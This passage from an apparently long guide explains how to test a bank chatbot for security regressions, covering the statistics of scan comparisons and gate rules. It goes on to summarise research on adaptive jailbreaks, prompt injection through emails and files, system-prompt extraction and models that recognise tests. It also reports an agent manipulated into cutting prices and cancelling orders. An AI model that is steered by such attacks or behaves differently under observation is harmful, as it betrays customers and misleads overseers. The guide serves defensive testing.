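| Tests in the suite | Runs | Task success, first run | Task success, last run | Safety pass rate in every run |
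|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 86 | 9 | 94.2% | 98.8% | 97% |
| 88 | 4 | 95.5% | 100% | 98% |
| 106 | 8 | 93.4% | 99.1% | 96% |
| 133 | 2 | 95.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

Whenever the suite stayed the same size, task success held steady or rose between the first run and the last, and it fell mainly when new tests were added. This could mean that the assistant was improving throughout, or that the developers were fixing the particular failures found by each new set of tests, but neither is visible in the overall trend.

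In the safety column, runs with the same number of tests always had the same pass rate, which changed only when the suite did. A developer who saw the rate fall from 98% to 96% between the suites of 88 and 106 tests could easily have mistaken the drop for a regression in the assistant.

The gate rejected two releases, both because the assistant cited evidence in only 50% of the cases that required it, below the required 80%. These were the first two runs in the series, so they had no earlier run to regress from. Removing the safety measure from the gate would not have changed any of the 38 decisions. The study therefore shows that a gate can catch a serious, persistent fault, but provides little evidence about whether a gate can detect a loss of security.

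Maiorano also asked two people to judge 60 of the test cases without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with the gate in 67% and 63% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.17 for the first and zero for the second. Part of the disagreement arose because 16 of the 20 failed cases had failed only for being too slow, which nobody could tell from the text. But a language-model judge rejected 9 of the 40 cases that had passed, for faults such as invented product features. A frozen suite would not have exposed those errors, since the same checks would have passed the same bad answers every time.

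## Telling a regression from chance

Suppose the records show that only the chatbot's model changed between the two scans. The old chatbot has 20 hits in 1,000 replies and the new one has 35. Because the backend draws replies at random, both numbers would probably change if the developers scanned again. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two equally secure chatbots. That probability is the *p-value*, and by convention a gap with a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant. For 20 and 35 hits, the p-value is 0.04.

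That would be just enough to call the change a regression, but the calculation assumes 1,000 independent replies. The developers collected five replies to each of 200 prompts, and a prompt that has worked once is more likely than the others to work again.

### How much replies to one prompt vary

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B). Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled all 70,080 replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flipped" if its labels were not all the same.

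| Temperature | Requests that flipped across five replies, average of four models | Single replies that disagreed with the majority label, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 9.7% |

With all temperatures combined, a single reply from Llama gave the wrong label for about 7.5% of requests. That figure applies only to Llama. Larsen treated the most common label among the 20 replies as the right one, so a request that got a harmful answer six times in 20 counted as refused. The 7.5% therefore doesn't measure how often a single reply misses an attack that sometimes works.

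Some of the flips came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, but the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for 9 of them. Others were switches between refusal and partial compliance, which many scanners don't distinguish. Across all 20 replies, 24.9% of requests flipped. With only two labels, this fell to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal. Larsen used plain harmful requests with no system prompt, so jailbreaks against a finished chatbot could give quite different flip rates.

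With a flip rate of 19.4%, the attack success rate (ASR) changes by less than 19 points between scans, because flips towards compliance and flips towards refusal partly cancel out. The flips matter more for verdicts on single prompts, and an attacker can exploit them by repeating a request. For requests that got a compliant reply at least once, the median expected number of tries to get one was two.

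Broadwater (2026) collected far more replies per prompt in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. The study used about 225 prompts from a public safety benchmark and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark. It then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

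In the three-reply test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures. A small group of prompts caused most of the failures, and several failed all three times. With more replies, the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two. Most estimates settled after 20 to 50 replies. Broadwater suggests running such tests automatically whenever a team deploys or updates a model.

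The paper also reports that failure probabilities rise with the number of replies, which is misleading. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, the expected failure rate is 2% whether the tester collects three replies or 100. Only the chance of seeing at least one failure rises, from 6% to 87%. Another weakness in the design is that Broadwater collected the fewest replies at higher temperatures, where estimates settled more slowly.

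### Why 1,280 replies are not 1,280 pieces of evidence

Broadwater's finding that failures cluster in a few prompts has a large effect on significance tests. Take a probe that reaches garak's cap of 256 prompts, with five replies to each. The old chatbot has 64 hits in 1,280 replies (5%) and the new one has 102 (8%). The statistic *z* is the difference divided by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.08 - 0.05}{\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1280} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1280}}} = 3.1$$

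Any *z* above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A *z* of 3.1 gives a p-value of 0.002, but this calculation assumes that all 1,280 replies are independent.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the replies to one prompt are. It is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between prompts. At ρ = 0, every prompt is equally likely to work. At ρ = 1, each prompt either always works or never does, so a second reply adds no information. With *k* replies per prompt, the variance of the ASR is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor called the *design effect*:

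$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k - 1)\rho$$

If ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 1,280 replies then carry about as much information as 305 independent ones, and *z* falls to 3.1 / √4.2 = 1.5. The p-value becomes 0.13, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. For the bank's 20 and 35 hits, the same correction raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.32.

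The value of 0.8 is an assumption, so developers should estimate ρ from their own reports. In the bank's earlier scan of 40 prompts, 12 of the 200 replies were hits. If 12 different prompts each worked once, ρ is about zero. If three prompts produced all the hits (5, 5 and 2), ρ is about 0.87. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) estimates values from about 0 to 0.9 for exam questions, so no single default is safe.

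The usual solution, recommended by Miller (2024) in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is to average the replies to each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. For the 12 hits, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points if they come from 12 prompts and 3.6 if they come from three. Inspect can do the same calculation through its setting for repeated runs, as Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals* notes.

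Prompts can also resemble each other. If a probe puts 16 requests into each of 16 role-play templates, its 256 prompts form 16 groups, because a template that works on a chatbot with one request may work with all 16. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the groups made the standard error three times as large. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes an Inspect option for naming such groups, and garak users can group the prompts in a script.

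garak calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, with 10,000 rounds by default. garak's documentation doesn't specify whether the bootstrap keeps the replies to one prompt together. If it resamples single replies, the intervals will be too narrow whenever ρ is well above zero, and the pipeline's gate will reach firm verdicts too often. The developers should check this in the code or calculate their own intervals.

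Indeed compared several ways to bootstrap repeated replies, using a simulated classifier with 70% accuracy. With 200 inputs and five runs each, resampling whole inputs with all their runs gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Resampling the runs again within each input made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary. Intervals from a majority vote of the five runs never contained the true value, because the vote is more accurate than a single run.

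In a security scan, a majority vote would hide intermittent attacks. An attack that works on 20% of tries succeeds in at least three out of five only about 6% of the time.

### How many prompts a scan needs

A non-significant result can mean that the chatbot is unchanged or that the scan was too small to detect a change. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a real change of a given size. With 256 prompts, five replies each and ρ at 0.8, the test would detect a real rise from 5% to 8% only about a third of the time.

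Researchers usually aim for 80% power. If each prompt gets one reply and the two scans use separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts that each scan needs is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.92}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Miller calculates a similar number, 969 questions, for detecting a 3-point difference in another example. Detecting smaller changes takes much larger scans. For example, the bank would need about 1,860 independent prompts per scan to detect its rise from 2% to 3.5%.

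Extra replies are a poor substitute for extra prompts when ρ is high. This table compares the width of the confidence interval with its width at one reply per prompt:

| ρ | Five replies per prompt | Unlimited replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 89% |

Five times as many prompts, with one reply each, would narrow the interval to 45% of its width whatever the value of ρ. But one reply per prompt would miss many intermittent attacks. A reasonable compromise is to use many prompts with two or three replies each, then collect 50 or more replies to the few prompts that gave mixed results.

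Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores doesn't solve the problem, and Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, a prompt that worked 40% of the time may never work, and one that worked 60% of the time may always work. The replies to each prompt vary less, but the differences between prompts grow, and collecting more replies per prompt can't average them out. In one of Miller's examples, these differences triple.

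### Comparing the same prompts

The calculation of 1,060 prompts does not account for the fact that both chatbots answer the same prompts in a frozen suite. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, and comparing the two chatbots' answers prompt by prompt removes much of that variation.

The simplest case has one reply per prompt. Suppose the developers send 100 prompts to each chatbot. On the new chatbot, 12 prompts turn from pass to fail and four turn from fail to pass. The other 84 have the same verdict as before, so they don't help to show which chatbot is weaker. If the two chatbots are equally secure, each of the 16 changes is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is

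$$\frac{1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1}{2^{16}} = 0.038$$

A two-sided test doubles this to about 0.08, because it also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. This is called the exact McNemar test. The ASR has risen by 8 points, but the p-value is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. If 13 prompts had got worse and three had got better, the p-value would have been 0.02.

With several replies per prompt, the developers can calculate each prompt's share of hits in both scans and subtract one from the other. The standard error of the ASR's change is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. How much this helps depends on whether the same prompts tend to work on both chatbots. These are the results for the rise from 5% to 8%, with five replies per prompt and ρ at 0.8:

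| Correlation between the prompts' success rates on the two chatbots | *z* with 256 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 890 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 475 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 310 |

So the result that was inconclusive at 1.5 can become significant with no new data. The same attacks will probably still work after an edit to the system prompt, so the correlation will be high. A new model from another company may have quite different weaknesses, so pairing helps less when the bank changes models.

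A short script can calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts:

```
import random

def interval(old, new, rounds=10_000):
    # each prompt's share of hits, in the same order in both lists
    diff = [b - a for a, b in zip(old, new)]
    n = len(diff)
    means = sorted(sum(random.choices(diff, k=n)) / n
                   for _ in range(rounds))
    return means[int(0.025 * rounds)], means[int(0.975 * rounds)]
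```

This interval applies to all attacks of the same kind, including prompts that aren't in the suite. If the question is only whether the new chatbot does worse on these 256 prompts, the only source of chance is random variation in the replies, and *z* is about 6.9. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its guidance on AI benchmarks, where intervals are wider if they allow for the choice of questions.

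High correlation between replies therefore makes the change on these particular prompts almost certain, but raises real doubt about whether the new chatbot is weaker overall. The developers have good reason to look at the prompts where results got worse, but attackers can use other prompts, so the wider interval is the better basis for a decision about the whole chatbot.

### False alarms across many probes

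garak reports each probe separately, and a developer will naturally look for the ones that got worse. Suppose the chatbot hasn't changed and the developers run independent tests on 100 probes at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$$

On average there will be five false alarms, about half of which will look like improvements. Real probes aren't fully independent, since several may use the same trick, so false alarms tend to occur in groups.

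The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each probe needs a p-value below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but makes real rises harder to detect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real rise would have only about a 25% chance after the correction. Restoring the 80% chance would take 2.4 times as many prompts for every probe.

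The less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged probes, rather than the chance of having any. The developers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.0005, the second with 0.001, the third with 0.0015, and so on. They find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, then flag that probe and all those before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0011 and 0.0018, and all the others exceed their limits, the procedure flags four probes, while the Bonferroni correction would flag only the first.

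Another option is to scan the flagged probes again and keep only the alarms that recur in the same direction:

| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 100 unchanged probes | Chance of catching a real rise |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 80% |
| Bonferroni | 5% | 25% |
| Same alarm in two independent comparisons | 12% | 64% |

For security testing, a repeat scan is often the best choice, because it misses fewer regressions than the Bonferroni correction and requires extra testing only for the flagged probes. The developers have to collect new replies from both chatbots, because reusing an unusually lucky baseline would cause the same false alarm twice. They also need new prompts from the same probes if the conclusion is to apply beyond the original prompts.

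The developers can also reduce the number of tests by choosing a few groups of attacks before the scan, such as data leakage and unauthorised actions. They can still look through the other probes for ideas, as long as they don't treat the worst of 100 results as if it were the only test. Indeed treats its ten comparisons this way, as descriptions instead of formal tests.

### What zero hits can rule out

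An attack that rarely works can easily fail on every trial in a scan, so a probe with no hits doesn't show that the true ASR is zero. If the true ASR is *p*, the chance of no hits in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a scan with no hits rules out only success rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit.

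| Independent trials without a hit | Highest ASR still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 replies come from 60 prompts with five replies each, the cautious limit is 4.9%, the limit for 60 trials. The developers can't justify a lower limit by estimating ρ from this scan, because the verdicts don't vary. If the question is about a single prompt, however, 300 separate replies to it count as 300 trials.

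Microsoft's *Statistical Fields*, part of the documentation for an evaluation tool, recommends at least 20 trials, and typically 30, for critical production gates. That is enough to expose a common failure. But if an attack fails in all 30 trials, it could still work one time in eleven, which is too often for a failure such as disclosing customer data.

Plain bootstrapping fails here because every sample drawn from 300 passes contains zero hits. The resulting interval runs from 0% to 0%, so a gate that checks only the upper limit will treat a probe with 30 clean replies the same as one with 3,000. UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval for rates near zero. For no hits in 300 trials, its upper limit is about 1.3%, slightly higher than the 1% above because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

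All these limits assume a perfect detector. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that accounting for sampling variation doesn't correct a systematic measurement error. If a detector misses every breach, 3,000 passes give no information about the breach rate.

### A gate rule

The developers can combine these methods into a rule for the full scan before a release. They should write the rule down before they see any results, starting with the smallest rise in the ASR that would matter to the bank. Here that rise is 2 percentage points, or two more successes per 100 attacks. The security team should choose this number because it is a judgement about risk.

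They then calculate a confidence interval for the change, using the same prompts for both chatbots and resampling whole prompts:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is below 2 points | Pass |
| The whole interval is above zero and the measured rise is at least 2 points | Block |
| Anything else | Rerun once with more prompts |

The pipeline starts the rerun automatically. Sending the same prompts again would help little if ρ is high, because going from five replies to ten hardly narrows the interval. The bank should therefore keep a second frozen set of prompts in reserve and include it in the baseline. The pipeline combines both sets and applies the same rule, and a person decides if the result is still unclear.

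The rule tests the data up to twice, which can raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 8% with 95% intervals. Using 97% intervals for both tests keeps the rate near 5%. In the script above, this means replacing 0.025 and 0.975 with 0.015 and 0.985.

For the rise from 5% to 8%, with 256 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the two chatbots, the 97% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2 points. This includes zero, so the pipeline sends another 256 prompts. If the rise across all 512 prompts is 2.8 points, the interval narrows to 0.6–5.0 points, and the gate blocks the release.

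The bank's rise from 2% to 3.5% is harder to tell from chance. On the same assumptions, the interval for 200 prompts runs from −0.9 to 3.9 points. If a rerun with 200 more prompts also shows a rise of 1.5 points, the combined interval still includes zero, running from −0.2 to 3.2. The new chatbot may be slightly weaker, but the scans aren't enough to show it, so someone has to read the hits and decide.

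The rule suits the total ASR and perhaps three groups of attacks chosen in advance. With those four comparisons, the chance of wrongly blocking an unchanged chatbot is at most about 10%. An alarm on a single probe should only trigger a second scan. The quick scan on pull requests is too small for this rule. Under the same assumptions, its 40 prompts have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ASR from 5% to about 19%, but would miss most smaller rises.

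The developers should keep the same baseline for several releases. If they compare each release only with the previous one, five rises of 1.5 points could all pass and add up to 7.5 points. They should also test the gate by comparing the current chatbot with itself on several days. If the gate blocks an unchanged chatbot much more often than expected, something other than the chatbot is varying, such as the backend or the judge.

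Severe failures need a separate rule. Suppose the old chatbot never disclosed another customer's data in 300 replies, and the new one does so once. The difference would not be statistically significant, since a single disclosure could easily be due to chance. It is still a breach, and one confirmed case may be enough to block the release. The bank should list such failures in advance, such as disclosing customer data or freezing the wrong card.

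A finding should be marked "confirmed" once a person has read the reply or the test system's records show the forbidden action. The attack doesn't have to work again, because one that works one time in twenty will usually fail five times in a row. The developers can send the prompt another 100 times to estimate how often it works, but they shouldn't drop the finding if it never does. They should also try the prompt on the old chatbot. If the old chatbot discloses the data too, the failure isn't a regression. Blocking the release would then leave customers with the same flaw, so the bank needs to fix the live version as well.

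## What a clean scan leaves untested

If the bank's next chatbot gets through the full scan without a hit, the result shows only that, with this configuration, these prompts drew no reply that these detectors marked as a breach. The upper limit this sets on the true success rate applies only to attacks similar to those in the scan.

An attack success rate (ASR) is also an average, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can reuse it freely. If one prompt in 10,000 always succeeds and the rest always fail, the true ASR is 0.01%, and a scan of 300 random prompts will miss the flaw 97% of the time.

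### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a fixed prompt, an attacker can adjust to a refusal. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested such adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, refined it over many attempts, and reached success rates above 90% against most of the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled the scoring.

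Three of the defences show the size of the change:

| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2% | 96% |

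These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see a filter's confidence score, which a bank customer could not. So the 95% figure can't be used to predict results for the bank's chatbot. Still, all three defences would have passed a scan that used the fixed attacks.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. With Qwen3-4B, the average ASR was 21.7% for the most successful fixed attack on each defence and 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The choice of test cases may explain part of the difference, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

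Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including all seven that He and colleagues tested. For three of the seven, MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON, He and colleagues measured an adaptive ASR of at most 50%, while Nasr and colleagues reached between 71% and 96%. An adaptive ASR depends on the attacker's skill and budget and on the underlying model, so, like a scanner's score, it isn't a fixed property of a defence.

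A scan can also come back clean because it stopped too early. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, none of the five defences that relied on a model had failed completely, though all had begun to leak. In longer campaigns all five failed, the first at round 39 and the last at round 277. The attacker typically got almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in a single round. A scan of 250 prompts, or even 2,000, could have stopped well before that round.

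One defence held through three runs of 5,000 attacks. It was a filter, written in ordinary code, that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. The test for leaks also searched for the exact text of the secrets, so a reply that gave a secret in disguised form could have passed both the filter and the test. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

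Fixed attacks have become especially weak against the newest models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes. Many of garak's public probes are fixed, so if the bank uses them to compare two recent models, both may score close to zero even if one is much easier for an adaptive attacker to break.

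Adapting a prompt doesn't require specialist tools. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) ran two public sets of harmful requests through software that developers normally use to improve prompts. Open-weight models' replies became much more dangerous on average.

### Scores that improve on public prompts

The people who train models and filters can also read public probes, so a lower ASR may not mean better resistance to new attacks. There is little direct evidence that developers have trained on a scanner's probes. Most studies compare public prompts with new or reworded ones, which can reveal a gap in ASR without proving its cause.

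Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails, which are models that check prompts for harmful content. The test used 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. These are the results for three of the guardrails:

| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
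| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Of the three guardrails, the one with the best public score did worse on the new prompts than the one with the worst. But the new prompts also differed in style. Many presented a harmful request as corporate or academic work, which may have been harder for the guardrails to handle regardless of their training data. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

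*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a public detector had an F1 score of 1.0 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0 on another set. *GuardNet* attributes the gap to memorisation. However, the second set comes from JailbreakBench, whose harmful examples are largely plain requests, and a detector built to spot injected instructions may not be meant to flag those.

Stronger evidence comes from tests that keep a request's purpose but change its wording. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) used a model to rewrite requests from two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, without their openly alarming language. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. GPT-4o complied with none of the original AdvBench requests but 81% of the rewritten ones.

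The exact size of the rise is uncertain. GPT-5.1 rewrote the requests and judged the replies, and it applied different criteria before and after the rewriting. Some rewritten requests were set in an invented world, so the judge also had to decide whether the advice would work in the real world. Even so, the models seem to have refused the original requests largely because of their wording.

Golchin and Wetter also found that many of AdvBench's requests are similar to each other. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of its 520 requests were distinct, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. Refusing 50 versions of one request is closer to passing one test than 50.

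Training a model against attacks can bring real improvement, but a different attacker might do better than the one used in training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI used its attacks in training GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were not part of the training, so the model hasn't just memorised answers, but the attacker was the one it had trained against. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes the general problem that safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

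To test whether a model has only learned to resist the public attacks, the bank can write its own versions and keep them out of public repositories. If a new model does better on the public set but not on the private one, the developers shouldn't count the improvement as added security. The provider of a hosted model also receives the prompts, so the bank should check whether the contract allows the provider to train on them.

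### Documents, tools and other customers' data

A scan of the bare model doesn't test most of what makes the bank's chatbot dangerous. If customers can upload receipts to support payment disputes, an attacker could put instructions in one, and the chatbot might follow them and look up another customer's account. The REST connection described earlier carries only a customer's message, so garak can't use it to place anything in an uploaded file or a document store. Derczynski and colleagues say garak doesn't address problems in the wider system, such as code execution or weak access controls.

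*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind of attack, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a file or a web page. To win, they generally had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

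In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks normal. A detector that checks only the text of the reply would record a pass, so the competition also used software to check which actions the agent had taken. The bank needs to check actions too, using the records from its imitation tools.

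The competition's rates don't transfer directly to the bank. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while outsiders usually wouldn't. But participants had only one turn to succeed, and the average includes many clumsy attempts.

The same model can also be safe in one application and weak in another. VentureBeat compared test results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

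A scan of the bare model can also make an application look worse than it is. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how its model Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

Many of the worst failures involve no offensive text. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel a different customer's order. A detector for toxic or illegal content would have flagged none of this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a jailbreak that produces unsafe text is not equivalent to an agent that sends an unauthorised email, though both can count as one hit in an attack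 success rate.

These attacks also occur outside laboratories. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to use against AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory.

For some of these risks, an ordinary software test is better than a scan. The tool that freezes cards should check that the card belongs to the logged-in customer, regardless of the model's output. Developers can test that rule directly, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive an attacker is.

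### Languages, images and long conversations

When Derczynski and colleagues described garak in 2024, all its probes were in English. Developers can now translate prompts with buffs, but the detector also has to work in the language of the replies. A detector that searches for English refusal phrases will probably count a Polish refusal as a hit, and one that searches for harmful English words will miss a harmful reply in Polish.

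Results in one language don't reliably predict results in another. Young cites work on ten languages which found that models handled plain harmful requests more safely in widely used languages but were also more vulnerable to deliberate attacks in them. Young's own tests used only single messages in English, so the guardrail results don't cover other languages or conversations of several messages.

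Long conversations need their own tests because each message can seem harmless when read alone. An attacker might begin with general questions about payment disputes and move gradually towards another customer's case. PyRIT's dialogues can reproduce this gradual shift, but single-prompt probes can't. Dziemian and colleagues didn't test it either, because their agents responded to one attack and then stopped.

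Images create a similar gap. If the bank's chatbot accepts photographs of receipts, an attacker can write instructions in the picture, and a filter that checks only typed text won't detect them. The developers should list every type of input customers can send, in every language the bank supports, and mark each combination that no scan has covered. Otherwise people could easily assume that a clean scan of typed English covers the whole chatbot.

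### Models that recognise a test

Developers have reported signs that some recent models can detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a scan might behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, which would make the ASR too low. It might also treat the scenario as unreal and do something it would otherwise refuse, which would make the ASR too high. There is little direct evidence of how often either happens in garak or PyRIT scans.

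Scans give a model plenty of clues that it is being tested. Public attack prompts are likely to be in its training data, and Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers seldom state their aims as openly as these prompts do. garak's default system prompt doesn't resemble that of a real product. An account belonging to "Test Customer 1" with a balance of exactly £1,000 is another clue.

The effect of recognising a test should largely cancel out of a comparison if the old and new chatbots recognise it equally often and react in the same way. But if the new model is better at recognising tests, its ASR could fall without any change in how it responds to customers. The developers can check for this by running the same attacks in two settings, one obviously artificial and one with realistic invented customers and ordinary earlier messages. A large difference in ASR between the settings would suggest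 that test recognition is affecting the results, although the extra conversation could also affect the attack in other ways.

### Why known attacks are still worth running

Fixed prompts are still useful because old attacks get through many defences. In Young's study, the ten guardrails together let through 46% of a public collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. Role-play jailbreaks such as DAN were prominent among the prompts that defeated at least seven of the ten. A complete chatbot has other protections, but these results would still matter to a bank that relied on one of these guardrails.

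Attackers reuse strategies that work, and some strategies in the prompt-injection competition succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several model families. Somebody who learns one of them can try it on many targets with little effort. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. A scanner's fixed probes can check that this basic protection is still in place, and the 48-cent quick scan can catch careless changes such as a deleted rule.

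A hit is stronger evidence than a pass. If a person confirms that the chatbot disclosed another customer's data, the scanned configuration has a flaw, even if the prompt was old or the test was unrealistic in other ways. A pass could mean either that the chatbot is secure or that the attack was weak. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that evaluators can't prove a defence is robust and can only try hard to break it and fail.

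### Agents that choose the attacks

Automated agents are meant to close the gap between fixed probes and skilled attackers. The operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent picks the attacks, runs them and uses the results to decide what to try next. In May 2026, the security company Dreadnode claimed in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that its agent reduces this work from weeks to hours.

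The evidence is one case study. The agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout with 68 harmful goals and finished in about three hours, without the operator writing any code. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 separate trials, and reported an ASR of 85%. The paper's own breakdown of the attacks gives a lower figure:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
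| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% comes from 573 "findings", but only 421 attacks got at least partial compliance. The other 152 findings must be refusals, and the paper also rates 152 findings as low in severity. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so even the 59.5% needs checking by hand.

The claim about time is also weaker than the title suggests. The paper didn't compare the agent with experts doing the same job. It acknowledges that a comparison would need controlled experiments and that a full assessment would take days. The case study does show that one person can run hundreds of varied attacks in an afternoon, which could be a big improvement for a bank without a red team.

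Automated attackers have become stronger in other tests. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants together broke all of a selected group of scenarios, while an automated search broke 69% of them. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios modelled on the prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The two studies used different targets and conditions, so they don't measure a trend precisely. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, and the agents available to the bank may be much weaker.

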